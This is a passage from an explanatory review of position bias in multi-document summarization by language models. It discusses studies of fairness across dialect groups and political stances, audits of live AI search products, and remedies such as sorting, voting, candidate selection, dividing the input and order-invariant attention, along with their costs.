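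When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize sorted documents, the effect of the order varied by collection. Faithfulness on Multi-XScience was 67.6 percent with the most relevant documents first, 62.1 percent with them in the middle and 68.2 percent with them last. On PubMed and ArXiv, the middle was the best place for the most relevant sections, by a small margin. In the sets of 100 documents, faithfulness was 62.7 percent with the relevant ones first and 84.6 percent with them last. These figures are averages over different summaries, and the researchers don't report how much the summaries of any one set changed.

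## Audits of fairness under reordering

Suppose a city council asks residents whether to close a street to cars, and a summarizer condenses their replies for the councillors. If the summary gives more weight to the replies at the top of the list, the people who wrote them gain influence over the decision. Researchers measure how well a summary represents each group of writers, and some check whether reordering the texts changes the result.

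### Three complaints

The shopkeepers on that street could have three different complaints about the summary.

- **Standing bias:** the summary gives their replies too little weight in every order. Reordering the replies wouldn't reveal this, because all the summaries would be unfair in the same way.
- **Order effect:** their replies get more weight when they come first than when they come later.
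- **Inconsistent treatment:** the council summarizes the same replies on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the shopkeepers' main objection appears only once. Run-to-run variation can cause this, and so can an order that changes between runs.

If the council always sorts the replies by date, it treats them more consistently, but the earliest writers keep any advantage from being first. Shuffling the replies before each run prevents any group from having a lasting advantage, though any one summary may still be lopsided.

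Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, make a related distinction between the fairness of a single summary and that of a collection of summaries. They give the example of a system that tends to overrepresent negative product reviews and so puts customers off good products. If it overrepresented negative reviews for half the products and positive ones for the other half, the collection would be balanced, but each customer would still read a slanted summary.

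### Tweets in three dialects

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) ran the most direct test of whether input order affects fairness, in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*. They used 25 sets of 90 tweets. Each set covers one topic and has 30 tweets each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. The dialect labels come from location and census data, and the researchers warn against treating them as the writers' race.

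Seven abstractive summarizers wrote five-sentence summaries of each set in four orders. Three of the orders kept each dialect together:

1. White-aligned, African-American, Hispanic-aligned
2. African-American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned
3. Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned, African-American

The fourth was the mixed order in which the dataset came, which the researchers call "shuffled".

To measure representation, they computed the cosine similarity between the summary S and the tweets of each group, D_g. The fairness gap follows from these similarities:

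fairness gap = max_g sim(S, D_g) − min_g sim(S, D_g)

Each group had the same number of tweets, so a fair summary should be about equally similar to all three. If the groups had differed in size, the researchers would have had to decide whether fairness means equal or proportional representation.

Averaged over the seven models, the gap was 0.14 with the White-aligned tweets first, 0.09 with the African-American tweets first, 0.11 with the Hispanic-aligned tweets first and 0.04 with the tweets shuffled. Text quality hardly changed. Average ROUGE-L stayed between 0.14 and 0.15 and average BERTScore between 0.49 and 0.51, so a developer who looked only at these averages would not have noticed the problem. LED was an exception, with a BERTScore ranging from 0.39 to 0.47.

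#### Separating the order effect from standing bias

Each dialect comes first, second and third once across the three grouped orders, so the two effects can be estimated separately. The first-place advantage in the table is a group's average similarity when it comes first, minus its average in the other two places. The standing gap is the highest group's average similarity over all three grouped orders, minus the lowest group's. Both are calculated from the similarity scores that Olabisi and Agrawal report.

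| Model | Gap, White-aligned first | Gap, African-American first | Gap, Hispanic-aligned first | Gap, shuffled | First-place advantage | Standing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| LED | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| PEGASUS | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
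| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

BART mainly shows an order effect. The similarity of its summaries to the White-aligned tweets was 0.64 when those tweets came first, and 0.41 and 0.44 when they didn't. Similarity to the other two dialects rose by about as much when their tweets came first.

By contrast, Claude 3 Opus's summaries were most similar to the White-aligned tweets and least similar to the African-American ones in all four orders, and which group's tweets came first made almost no difference. Claude would look like the fairest of the seven models to a developer who tested only for order effects, but its gap in similarity between groups was larger than BART's when the tweets were shuffled.

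GPT-3.5 has both problems, and they can cancel out. Its gap was only 0.02 when the African-American tweets came first, because being first offset the lower similarity they otherwise had. An audit using only this order would have found GPT-3.5 almost perfectly fair, but the gap was six times as large when the White-aligned tweets came first.

Almost all of the advantage went to the group placed first in the input. For most models, the groups placed second and third did equally well. Truncation may explain part of this for BART, which normally accepts about 1,024 tokens. If a tweet averages 20 tokens, 90 tweets come to 1,800, so BART would never process the last ones. But LED and PRIMERA accept several times as much text, and they also gave the first group a large advantage.

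#### What the fairness gap can miss

Claude's persistent gap may have a harmless cause, because cosine similarity reflects style as well as content. A summary in standard English may be closer to the White-aligned tweets because of its wording, even if it covers all the writers' opinions equally well. BART's summaries are less affected because they copy more of the tweets' words. Someone would have to read the summaries and check whose points they contain to know whether wording explains the gap.

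Random error also inflates the fairness gap, because the gap is the difference between the best and worst scores. If the random error in each group's score on a topic had a standard deviation of 0.10, the averages over 25 topics would have a standard error of 0.02, and the expected gap between three equally represented groups would be about 0.03. The average gap for the shuffled order, 0.04, is hardly larger. Olabisi and Agrawal report no repeated runs from which to estimate the actual error. But noise of this size couldn't explain BART's results.

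Individual summaries may have been unbalanced even though the gaps were small when the tweets were shuffled. Each reported gap is the difference between the groups' average scores over all 25 topics, so a summary that favours one dialect can cancel out a summary that favours another. Even a program that read only the first 30 tweets of a shuffled list would usually get a small gap, because about ten of those tweets would come from each group.

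Olabisi and Agrawal tested whether summarizers favour early text by counting the words that summaries shared with each tweet. When the tweets were grouped by dialect, summaries from BART, LED and PRIMERA shared up to three times as many words with the early tweets. When the tweets were shuffled, they found no notable preference. They conclude that the models favour early text only when it is linguistically similar, but they tested only one shuffled order per topic and one way of grouping the tweets. Grouping them by length or by opinion would show whether dialect matters or whether any block of similar texts has the same effect.

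The researchers also tested three extractive systems. Their average gap in similarity was between 0.04 and 0.07 in the grouped orders and 0.03 in the shuffled one. One of them, TextRank, ranks sentences by their links to other sentences, as LexRank does. Its ROUGE-L still varied slightly with order, from 0.21 to 0.23, possibly because tweets often lack a full stop. Software that splits the joined text into sentences may merge the end of one tweet with the start of the next, so reordering the tweets would then create different sentences.

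### Two studies of political news

Two more recent studies tested whether a news summary favours the political side that comes first, and they seem to disagree. In a December 2025 experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ma found an advantage for the first article. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that order made no significant difference and concluded that position bias is no longer a severe problem.

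| | Ma | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Abortion | 181 news events |
| Articles per summary | 3 | 3 to 9 |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters |
| Orders | All six | One random order, and one each with a left, centre or right article first |
| Comparison | Each article's similarity to the summary, by position | Overall quality and political balance, by order |
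| Result | First article closer by BERTScore | No significant differences |

#### The advantage of the first article

Ma took the articles from six American news outlets, labelled their stances by hand and put articles of similar length in each of the 40 sets, so longer articles could not give one side an advantage.

Articles supporting abortion rights had a BERTScore 0.038 higher when placed first than when placed second, and 0.028 higher than when placed third. The corresponding differences were 0.027 and 0.028 for neutral articles, and 0.024 and 0.021 for opposing ones. As in the tweet experiment, only the first position gave an advantage.

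Ma's statistical test treats the 240 scores for each stance as independent, although every article appears six times. This probably makes the test too conservative, because it counts differences among articles as random error. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the test, but its practical size is hard to judge because there is no way to convert 0.03 points of BERTScore into a number of sentences.

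Ma believes that the model picks up the vocabulary and line of argument of the first article. An overview might, for example, use "reproductive rights" in one order and "protecting the unborn" in another while reporting the same facts. No human readers checked whether this happened. The comparisons are also within each stance, so they don't show whether Gemini favoured one side in every order.

#### Why the other study could miss it

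Huang and colleagues grouped 742 articles by event and labelled each one left, centre or right according to a published rating of its outlet. They scored each summary's quality by comparing it with its source articles. Reordering typically changed ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02.

These quality scores can't show the effect Ma found because they combine all the source articles. Suppose the first of three articles always scores 0.03 higher than it would elsewhere. Every order has one first article, so the average over the three stays the same, even though which side benefits depends on the order.

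The fairness measures are more relevant, but some of them can stay the same when a summary's political lean reverses. In one, a classifier labels every summary sentence left, centre or right, and the researchers subtract the smallest share from the largest. A summary with 50 percent right-leaning, 40 percent left-leaning and 10 percent centrist sentences scores 40 points, and it would still score 40 if putting a left-leaning article first swapped the two larger shares. A second measure compares the political mix of the summary with that of the articles, and it would also be unchanged by the swap if the articles were evenly balanced. A simpler test would check whether the share of left-leaning sentences rises when a left-leaning article comes first, but Huang and colleagues report these shares only for the random order.

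None of the 195 significance tests across the models, orders and fairness measures showed a difference. Even if order had no effect, about ten should have been significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The tests were probably too cautious, perhaps because they treated summaries of the same event as unrelated. Still, the average effect was only 0.06 standard deviations, so a large effect on these measures is unlikely.

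The two findings are compatible, because a summary can move closer to the first article while its overall quality and political gap stay the same. The two studies also used different models, which may respond differently to order. Applying Ma's comparison to the articles and models of Huang and colleagues could settle this. Each order would need repeated runs, because those models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and their summaries would have varied somewhat even without reordering.

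#### A possible bias against the centre

Huang and colleagues found signs of a standing bias. They gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order and expected each group to account for a third of the summary. Centrist content made up only 4 to 22 percent. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters produced 66 percent right-leaning content, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model produced 54 percent left-leaning content.

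Part of the shortfall in centrist articles may come from the classifier. The articles got their labels from their publishers, while the classifier labeled the summaries based on their text. If it rarely labels any text as centrist, centrist articles will seem underrepresented in the summaries even when the models treat them fairly. Running the classifier on the source articles would show how much of the shortfall it causes. The differences between models are better evidence, because the same classifier labeled all the summaries.

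### Minority opinions in public consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is a benchmark closer to consultations like the council's, with 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions. Eighteen language models summarized the opinions, and a separate model, trained for the task, scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each opinion.

For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model represented the writers who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions on all ten questions. These scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by 0.001.

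The random groups show that group size doesn't explain the difference, but they don't rule out an error by the scoring model. It may give unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains, and its representativeness scores correlated at only about 0.5 with human ratings. Some omissions are also reasonable. One unusual opinion came from a person who used AI for help with brewing kombucha, and few readers would expect a summary of 1,000 replies to include it.

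The researchers looked for an order effect by plotting the scores of GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model against each opinion's place in lists of 500 and 1,000. They found no consistent rise or fall. This is reassuring about long, mixed lists, but it is weaker evidence than a reordering test. The researchers averaged the scores in blocks of 20, which could hide an advantage for the first few opinions. They also didn't group the opinions by stance, and such grouping produced the large gaps in the tweet experiment.

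### Who sets the order

Researchers choose the order in an experiment, but in a product it usually follows from a decision made for another reason, so it can be unfair without anyone intending it. For example, a consultation website may list replies by date. If a campaign group asks its members to write on the same day, their replies will form a block, like the tweets of one dialect. A shop that sorts its reviews from five stars to one would put all the satisfied customers' reviews first.

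Web search adds another difficulty because website owners compete for a high rank. Ma warns that Google's AI Overviews may treat higher-ranked pages as more important, which would give high-ranking websites an advantage beyond the clicks they already get from their rank. But Ma's concern holds only if the summarizer receives the pages in ranked order, and outsiders can't see whether it does.

Two audits suggest that Google's AI Overviews do more than summarize the top search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews, which typically cited eight pages each. Almost 30 percent of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page of search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical questions, found that the overviews cited only 44 percent of the top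 five results.

These figures concern which pages an overview cites, and the model may also receive pages that it doesn't cite. The selection of pages may matter more for fairness than their order. If a group's pages never reach the summarizer, reordering the input can't make the summary represent that group, and a reordering test would not detect its absence.

### Repeated requests to live search products

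*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) provides more evidence about inconsistent treatment, from an audit of live products. The researchers used questions that could only be answered yes, no or mixed. When they repeated a question after five minutes, the answer changed for between 9 and 27 percent of the questions, even at temperature zero. In ordinary search results, the top ten all gave the same answer for only 16 percent of the questions. An ordinary results page shows this disagreement, but someone who reads a single generated answer may never learn of it.

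The cited sources also change. Auditors often compare two lists of sources using the Jaccard similarity, the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two answers cite six pages each and have three in common, the similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports averages between 0.32 and 0.43 for the same prompt on the same day. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared cited domains instead of sources and found about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

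One reason is that the search engines generate new searches for every answer, as *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) explains. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get summaries of different pages. If one of them gets the wrong answer about a medicine, that person can fairly complain, but the difference isn't instability in the summarizer, because it received different texts.

None of these audits varied the order of the sources, which outsiders can't control in a live product. Outsiders also can't tell which part of a product causes the variation. *Ask Again* (2026), which repeated requests on three web interfaces in July 2026, lists search, text generation, request routing and the company's own experiments as possible causes.

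A company could separate these causes by saving the pages from one request and summarizing them repeatedly, first in the same order and then in others. An outsider could give the cited pages to a similar model in several orders, much as Ma did with news articles, but the result would apply to that model and not to the product people use.

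## Trials of remedies

A developer whose summarizer reacts to the order of its input can put the input in a fixed order, combine several summaries, divide the input or change the model. Researchers have tried all of these remedies, but most measured only whether the summaries got better. A higher average score doesn't show that a summarizer has become more stable. To measure stability, a tester has to apply the remedy, reorder the input again and compare the new summaries with one another.

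### Sorting the documents

The cheapest remedy is to sort the documents by a fixed rule before summarizing them. For any reordering t of the input x:

S(sort(t(x))) = S(sort(x))

Sorting the documents by a fixed rule before summarization gives the summarizer the same text whatever order they arrived in, provided the rule depends only on the documents themselves and never produces a tie. No experiment is needed to show that this removes the effect of input order and leaves only run-to-run variation.

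But sorting leaves the summarizer's bias toward the first document in place and only determines which document benefits. In Ma's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote overviews that were closest to whichever article came first. If a news service sorted its articles by outlet name, it would pass any reordering test, but the outlet that comes first in the alphabet would have an unfair advantage in every summary that used its articles.

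Shuffling the articles before each request would spread the advantage across outlets, much as it did across dialects in the tweets that Olabisi and Agrawal studied, but two readers might then get different summaries of the same articles. A compromise would be to sort the articles by a number computed from each one's text with a hash function, which gives unrelated numbers to different texts. The same set of articles would then always have the same order, and no outlet would come first more often than expected by chance. Any single summary could still be slanted. Correcting a typing error would also give an article a new number and perhaps a new place, so the system would be more stable under reordering but somewhat less stable under light edits.

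Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Read Top News First*, chose the order deliberately. They observed that extractive news summarizers favour the beginning of the input, so they put the most important articles there. In one version, a small language model learns to predict each article's importance from this target:

yᵢ = ROUGE(dᵢ, reference) / Σⱼ ROUGE(dⱼ, reference)

Here dᵢ is an article and the reference is the human-written summary. The other version needs no training. It scores each article by its overlap with the first three sentences of all the other articles, so the most typical article comes first.

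The researchers tested both on Multi-News, the learned order with an extractive summarizer called PreSumm:

| Order of the articles | Sets in exactly the ideal order | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.8% | 46.25 |
| Longest first | 43.2% | 46.30 |
| Most typical first | 46.4% | 46.41 |
| Learned order | 51.7% | 46.57 |

The learned order, which requires an extra ranking model, raised ROUGE-1 by 0.32 points. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it tended to grow with the number of articles. Human raters compared summaries of 100 sets and found those from the learned order slightly more informative and useful, but slightly less concise.

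Zhao and colleagues measured quality but not stability. The learned version may not be fully stable, because its ranking model processes the articles as one joined text. The order in which the articles arrive could therefore affect their importance scores, and so the sorted order. Scoring each article separately would avoid this.

Sorting by importance may also be a poor choice for opinions. Starting with the article that most resembles the others makes sense for news, but if a council sorted residents' replies this way, the majority view would come first and unusual views last. Because the summarizer draws more on early text, this order would add to the majority's advantage in numbers.

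### Combining summaries of several orders

Another approach is to summarize the documents in several orders and combine the results. *LaMSUM* does this for reports of harassment. It splits the reports into chunks, shuffles each chunk several times, has a language model pick the most suitable reports from each ordering, and combines the choices by voting.

Taking a majority vote over several orders stabilizes the model's clear choices but leaves close ones almost as uncertain as before. Suppose the model picks a certain report in 80 percent of all orders. Two single runs with random orders would disagree about this report 32 percent of the time, while two majority votes, each over five random orders, would disagree only 11 percent of the time. For a report that the model picks in 60 percent of orders, voting would reduce the disagreement only from 48 to 43 percent.

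Shuffling within chunks has another limit. If the system fills chunks in the order the reports arrive, reordering the whole collection changes which reports compete with each other, and voting can't undo that.

Abstractive summaries contain new sentences, so a system can't combine them by counting votes for each sentence. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the documents in every possible order and then combine the summaries. On all five collections they tested, the combined summaries were less faithful than those from a single ordinary prompt. This may be because each round of rewriting gives the model another chance to make mistakes. The faithfulness measure may also have been too strict, because it penalizes accurate sentences that merge facts from two documents, and combined summaries may contain more of these.

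Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness by position but not how much the combined summaries varied. Some sensitivity to order could remain, because the model receives the summaries in some order when it combines them. The method also quickly becomes impractical, since five documents have 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320.

### Choosing among candidates

DeYoung and colleagues generated five candidate summaries from a single input order. For the trained models they used diverse beam search, which builds the candidates at the same time and penalizes each for resembling the others. They sampled GPT-4 five times at a temperature of 0.6. A program then chose the candidate that best matched the verdict expected from the sources.

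For the films, a classifier labelled each review as positive or negative, and the share of positive reviews became the target z. If v(c) is the measured sentiment of candidate c, the program chose the candidate with the smallest value of:

|v(c) − z|

The table shows how well the sentiment of the summaries matched the films' actual scores. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match. The last column shows what the method could achieve if it used the actual score as its target instead of an estimate.

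| System | R² before | R² after choosing | Change in ROUGE-1 | R² with the actual score as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.566 | −0.014 | 0.723 |
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.692 | −0.009 | 0.827 |
| PEGASUS | 0.530 | 0.694 | −0.016 | 0.799 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.749 | −0.014 | 0.890 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.769 | −0.012 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.814 | −0.007 | 0.914 |
| Human-written | 0.697 | | | |

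Weaker systems improved a lot, but GPT-4 barely improved. Variety among the candidate summaries contributed to the gains. When PRIMERA's candidates came from ordinary beam search, choosing among them raised R² only to 0.685, although ROUGE-1 didn't fall.

These gains are probably overstated, because the same sentiment model chose the summaries and then graded them. If it misjudges a candidate in a way that happens to match the target, the program picks that candidate and the grade improves, even though a reader would notice no difference. After selection, three of the six systems in the table have a higher R² than the human-written statements, and T5-Small comes within 0.005 of them, which is hard to believe of such a small system. A blind comparison gives some independent support, since two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries and significantly preferred the chosen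 ones. However, they drew the pairs from the 20% of cases where the sentiment had changed most.

A program that compares summaries only by sentiment can favor one with a broken sentence. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target sentiment was 0.37, so a summary ending in the stray words "The script" (0.406) beat an otherwise identical one without them (0.434).

#### Declining to answer

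For the medical reviews, RobotReviewer classified each trial as reporting a significant effect or not, and the majority result became the expected conclusion. If no candidate summary agreed with it, the system abstained. PRIMERA's macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.617, but it abstained on 28 percent of the reviews. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.628 to 0.653, but it abstained on 45 percent, and its accuracy on the rest was 64 percent, the same as its accuracy on all the reviews before the remedy.

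Abstaining makes sense in medicine, where a wrong summary can do more harm than a missing one. But a majority of trials is a questionable standard. Three small trials may each fail to find a significant effect even though their pooled data show one, and pooling such data is the purpose of a meta-analysis. The system would then reject the correct summary. Even when the researchers used the meta-analysis's actual result as the target instead, GPT-4 had no matching candidate for 41 percent of the reviews, which suggests that its five attempts usually reached the same conclusion.

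#### Whether choosing reduces order sensitivity

DeYoung and colleagues showed that their systems were sensitive to order and then proposed this remedy, but they didn't repeat the reordering test with it. For film sentiment, the remedy would probably reduce that sensitivity. The classifier labels each review separately, so the target is the same in every order, and choosing the candidate nearest the target should bring all the summaries closer to it.

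Content other than sentiment could vary as much as before, because the program would accept any summary with the right sentiment, whichever parts of the film it mentions. Abstaining could also add a new kind of instability if a system produced a summary for one order of the inputs and abstained for another.

### Dividing the input

A summarizer can also process a long input in parts. In hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes each part xᵢ separately and then summarizes the summaries:

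yᵢ = LLM(xᵢ), y = LLM(y₁, …, y_k)

In incremental summarization, it works through the parts in order and revises one running summary:

yᵢ = LLM(yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

Ravaut and colleagues tested both on MiddleSum, a set of 225 inputs whose important content starts at least 1,200 words in. They divided the inputs into blocks of about 1,500 words. For comparison, they also tried a prompt that asked the model to pay attention to the middle. These are the ROUGE-2 scores:

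| Model | Input limit, in tokens | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about the middle | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,000 | 10.96 | 10.70 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.82 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| Xgen-7B | 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.79 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 8,000 | 7.16 | 6.20 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,000 | 12.33 | 12.17 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

Mistral gained the most, while GPT-3.5 lost almost a third of its score with hierarchical summarization. Input limits may explain much of this. The inputs average about 11,000 tokens, so the four open models had to truncate many of them under the ordinary prompt. Dividing the inputs let these models process the whole text, but GPT-3.5 could already process most inputs whole. The open models' gains may therefore come from processing more text rather than from treating the middle more fairly. Another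 explanation for Mistral's gain is that its ordinary summaries of long papers and reports got worse as the researchers gave it more text.

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that division works well for scientific papers and seems to harm summaries of other texts, but the detailed scores don't consistently fit this pattern. By ROUGE-2, both methods improved Mistral's summaries in every domain and lowered GPT-3.5's scores even on scientific papers. Incremental summarization raised ROUGE-2 on government reports for all five models, but a score based on shared facts fell for Llama-2-7B and Xgen. Division lowered scores most on Multi-News, with considerable drops for both Llama models and GPT-3.5.

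Wan and colleagues found that both hierarchical and incremental summarization made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than the ordinary prompt did on every collection. With incremental summarization, the model tended either to keep the running summary, and so stay faithful to the first document, or to concentrate on the last one. The method replaced neglect of the middle with a preference for recent text. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't tune their prompts thoroughly, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

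They also told GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. Telling it to focus on the middle made the summaries more faithful to the middle document on two of the five collections. On PubMed, telling it to focus on the top worked best for the middle document. The researchers call such prompts moderately effective, but a developer would struggle to rely on an instruction that improves a different part of the input from the one it names. Xu and colleagues also got mixed results when they told video models to give every video equal attention.

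Neither group reordered the divided inputs to see whether the summaries stayed the same. Ravaut and colleagues did find that both methods made Llama-2-13B rely less on the opening of the input, which is evidence of a weaker position bias. In theory, hierarchical summarization should be more stable than incremental summarization when each part is one document. The model summarizes each document separately, so order matters only in the final step, where the input is much shorter, whereas order matters at every step of incremental summarization.

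### Training on varied inputs

If a model learned its preference for early text from its training data, different data might prevent it. The WCEP-10 models in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* may have learned to favour early articles because their training sets were partly sorted by relevance. Shuffling the articles would stop position from indicating relevance. The order of training matters too. Grenander and colleagues trained an extractive network first on shuffled articles and then on normal ones, and it relearned its preference for the opening.

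Recent evidence comes mainly from related tasks. *OpenDecoder* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Training it on shuffled documents reduced its reliance on position, and adding irrelevant documents made it even more robust. The paper compared answer quality, so it doesn't show how often an individual answer changed when the documents were reordered.

*ReFeed* (2025) comes closer to testing stability. The system revises a draft summary in response to feedback on its faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The researchers presented the feedback in four arrangements, one fully random and three with a particular kind of feedback always last. Training the model on feedback in varied order, rather than in a single order, led to better summaries whose quality varied less across the arrangements. This supports shuffling as a remedy, but the researchers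 reordered the feedback, not the source documents.

#### Training on altered words

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to wording. They trained BART on the original texts together with copies in which their own software had replaced influential words, and they added typing errors to both. They also varied the summary side of the network. During training, they mixed the decoder's internal vectors h with vectors ĥ computed from other words that the model considered likely:

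h̃ = 0.7h + 0.3ĥ

The final part of the training objective penalizes the model when its predictions for the varied versions differ from those for the original, which is close to training it directly to meet the invariance standard.

On texts with replaced words, the resulting system, DASum, had a ROUGE-1 of 38.15 on Gigaword, compared with 36.55 for SSTIA, the best earlier system, and 35.23 for ordinary BART. On CNN/Daily Mail, the scores were 42.17, 37.49 and 36.45. Of the parts removed in testing, the altered training texts mattered most, and leaving them out lowered the Gigaword score to 36.71. Training took about four hours on Gigaword and eight on CNN/Daily Mail, but Chen and colleagues warn that creating the altered copies could require substantial resources for large collections of long texts.

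This experiment did test robustness directly, by comparing scores on original and altered texts. DASum's scores fell less than those of the other systems, and its ROUGE-2 score on Gigaword fell by 2.22 points. But these are changes in averages, which can hide changes in individual summaries. The test also favours DASum, because the same software altered both its training texts and the test texts. Testing with paraphrases from a different source would show whether DASum had learned to handle new wording in general. The experiment didn't test reordering.

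In one example, the software changed "wildfire" to "bonfire", but DASum still wrote that winds were pushing a wildfire towards the Sun Valley ski area. The summary is true of the real event, and it counts as stable if the change is considered harmless. But it replaced what the altered text said with something more likely, which could produce an error when a text describes an unusual event. Training for stability should therefore include texts whose meaning has changed, so that the model also learns when to change its summary.

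### Processing the documents as an unordered set

Wang and colleagues changed how a language model processes documents without retraining it. Their method, PINE, lets every document attend to all the others, whereas a normal model lets each one attend only to those before it. PINE also ranks the documents by how strongly the model attends to them and uses this ranking, instead of their order in the prompt, to assign their positions. The words within each document keep their order.

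The researchers prove that this removes document order layer by layer. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order of the documents, neither do the vectors leaving it. The instructions come before the documents in the prompt, so their vectors never depended on document order. The model should therefore assign the same probabilities to the next word whatever order the documents are in, apart from rounding differences.

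This guarantee is stronger than any that voting or retraining offers, but it covers only stability. The model may still favour documents for other reasons. In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues found that summation turned position bias into length bias, presumably because longer documents have more tokens to add up. A summarizer built this way would need a separate test of whether it represents all its sources fairly and still writes good summaries. PINE also requires access to the model's internal computations, so customers of a commercial model can't add it themselves.

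### What the remedies cost

Suppose a summarizer receives ten documents of 2,000 tokens each, 20,000 in total, and every summary is 300 tokens long. Summarizing the documents in ten different orders takes 200,000 input tokens. Combining the ten summaries takes one more request of 3,000 input tokens. The last column assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and it excludes instructions and small helper models.

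| Method | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, with or without sorting | 1 | 20,000 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Incremental, one document at a time | 10 | 22,700 | 3,000 | 1.8 |
| Hierarchical, one document at a time | 11 | 23,000 | 3,300 | 1.8 |
| Five candidates from one order | 5 | 100,000 | 1,500 | 5.0 |
| Ten orders, then combined | 11 | 203,000 | 3,300 | 10.2 |

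Some services charge less for text they have just processed. This discount would make the five candidates much cheaper, because all five requests contain the same text, but it would save little on the ten orders, which mostly begin with different documents.

Dividing the input also saves computation. Ravaut and colleagues estimate that computation grows with l·n² for an ordinary prompt and l·n·m for a divided one, where l is the summary length, n the input length and m the block length. With 20,000 tokens in blocks of 2,000, the divided version needs about a tenth of the computation. But a customer who pays by the token pays nearly twice as much as for one summary.

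Testing a remedy further multiplies the number of tokens it uses. A modest test with ten orders and ten repeats of one order needs 20 final summaries per set of documents. The plain summarizer needs 400,000 input tokens for this, while the method that combines ten orders needs 4.06 million, or 406 million for 100 sets. DeYoung and colleagues spent about $500 on their experiments, even with a reduced reordering test for GPT-4.
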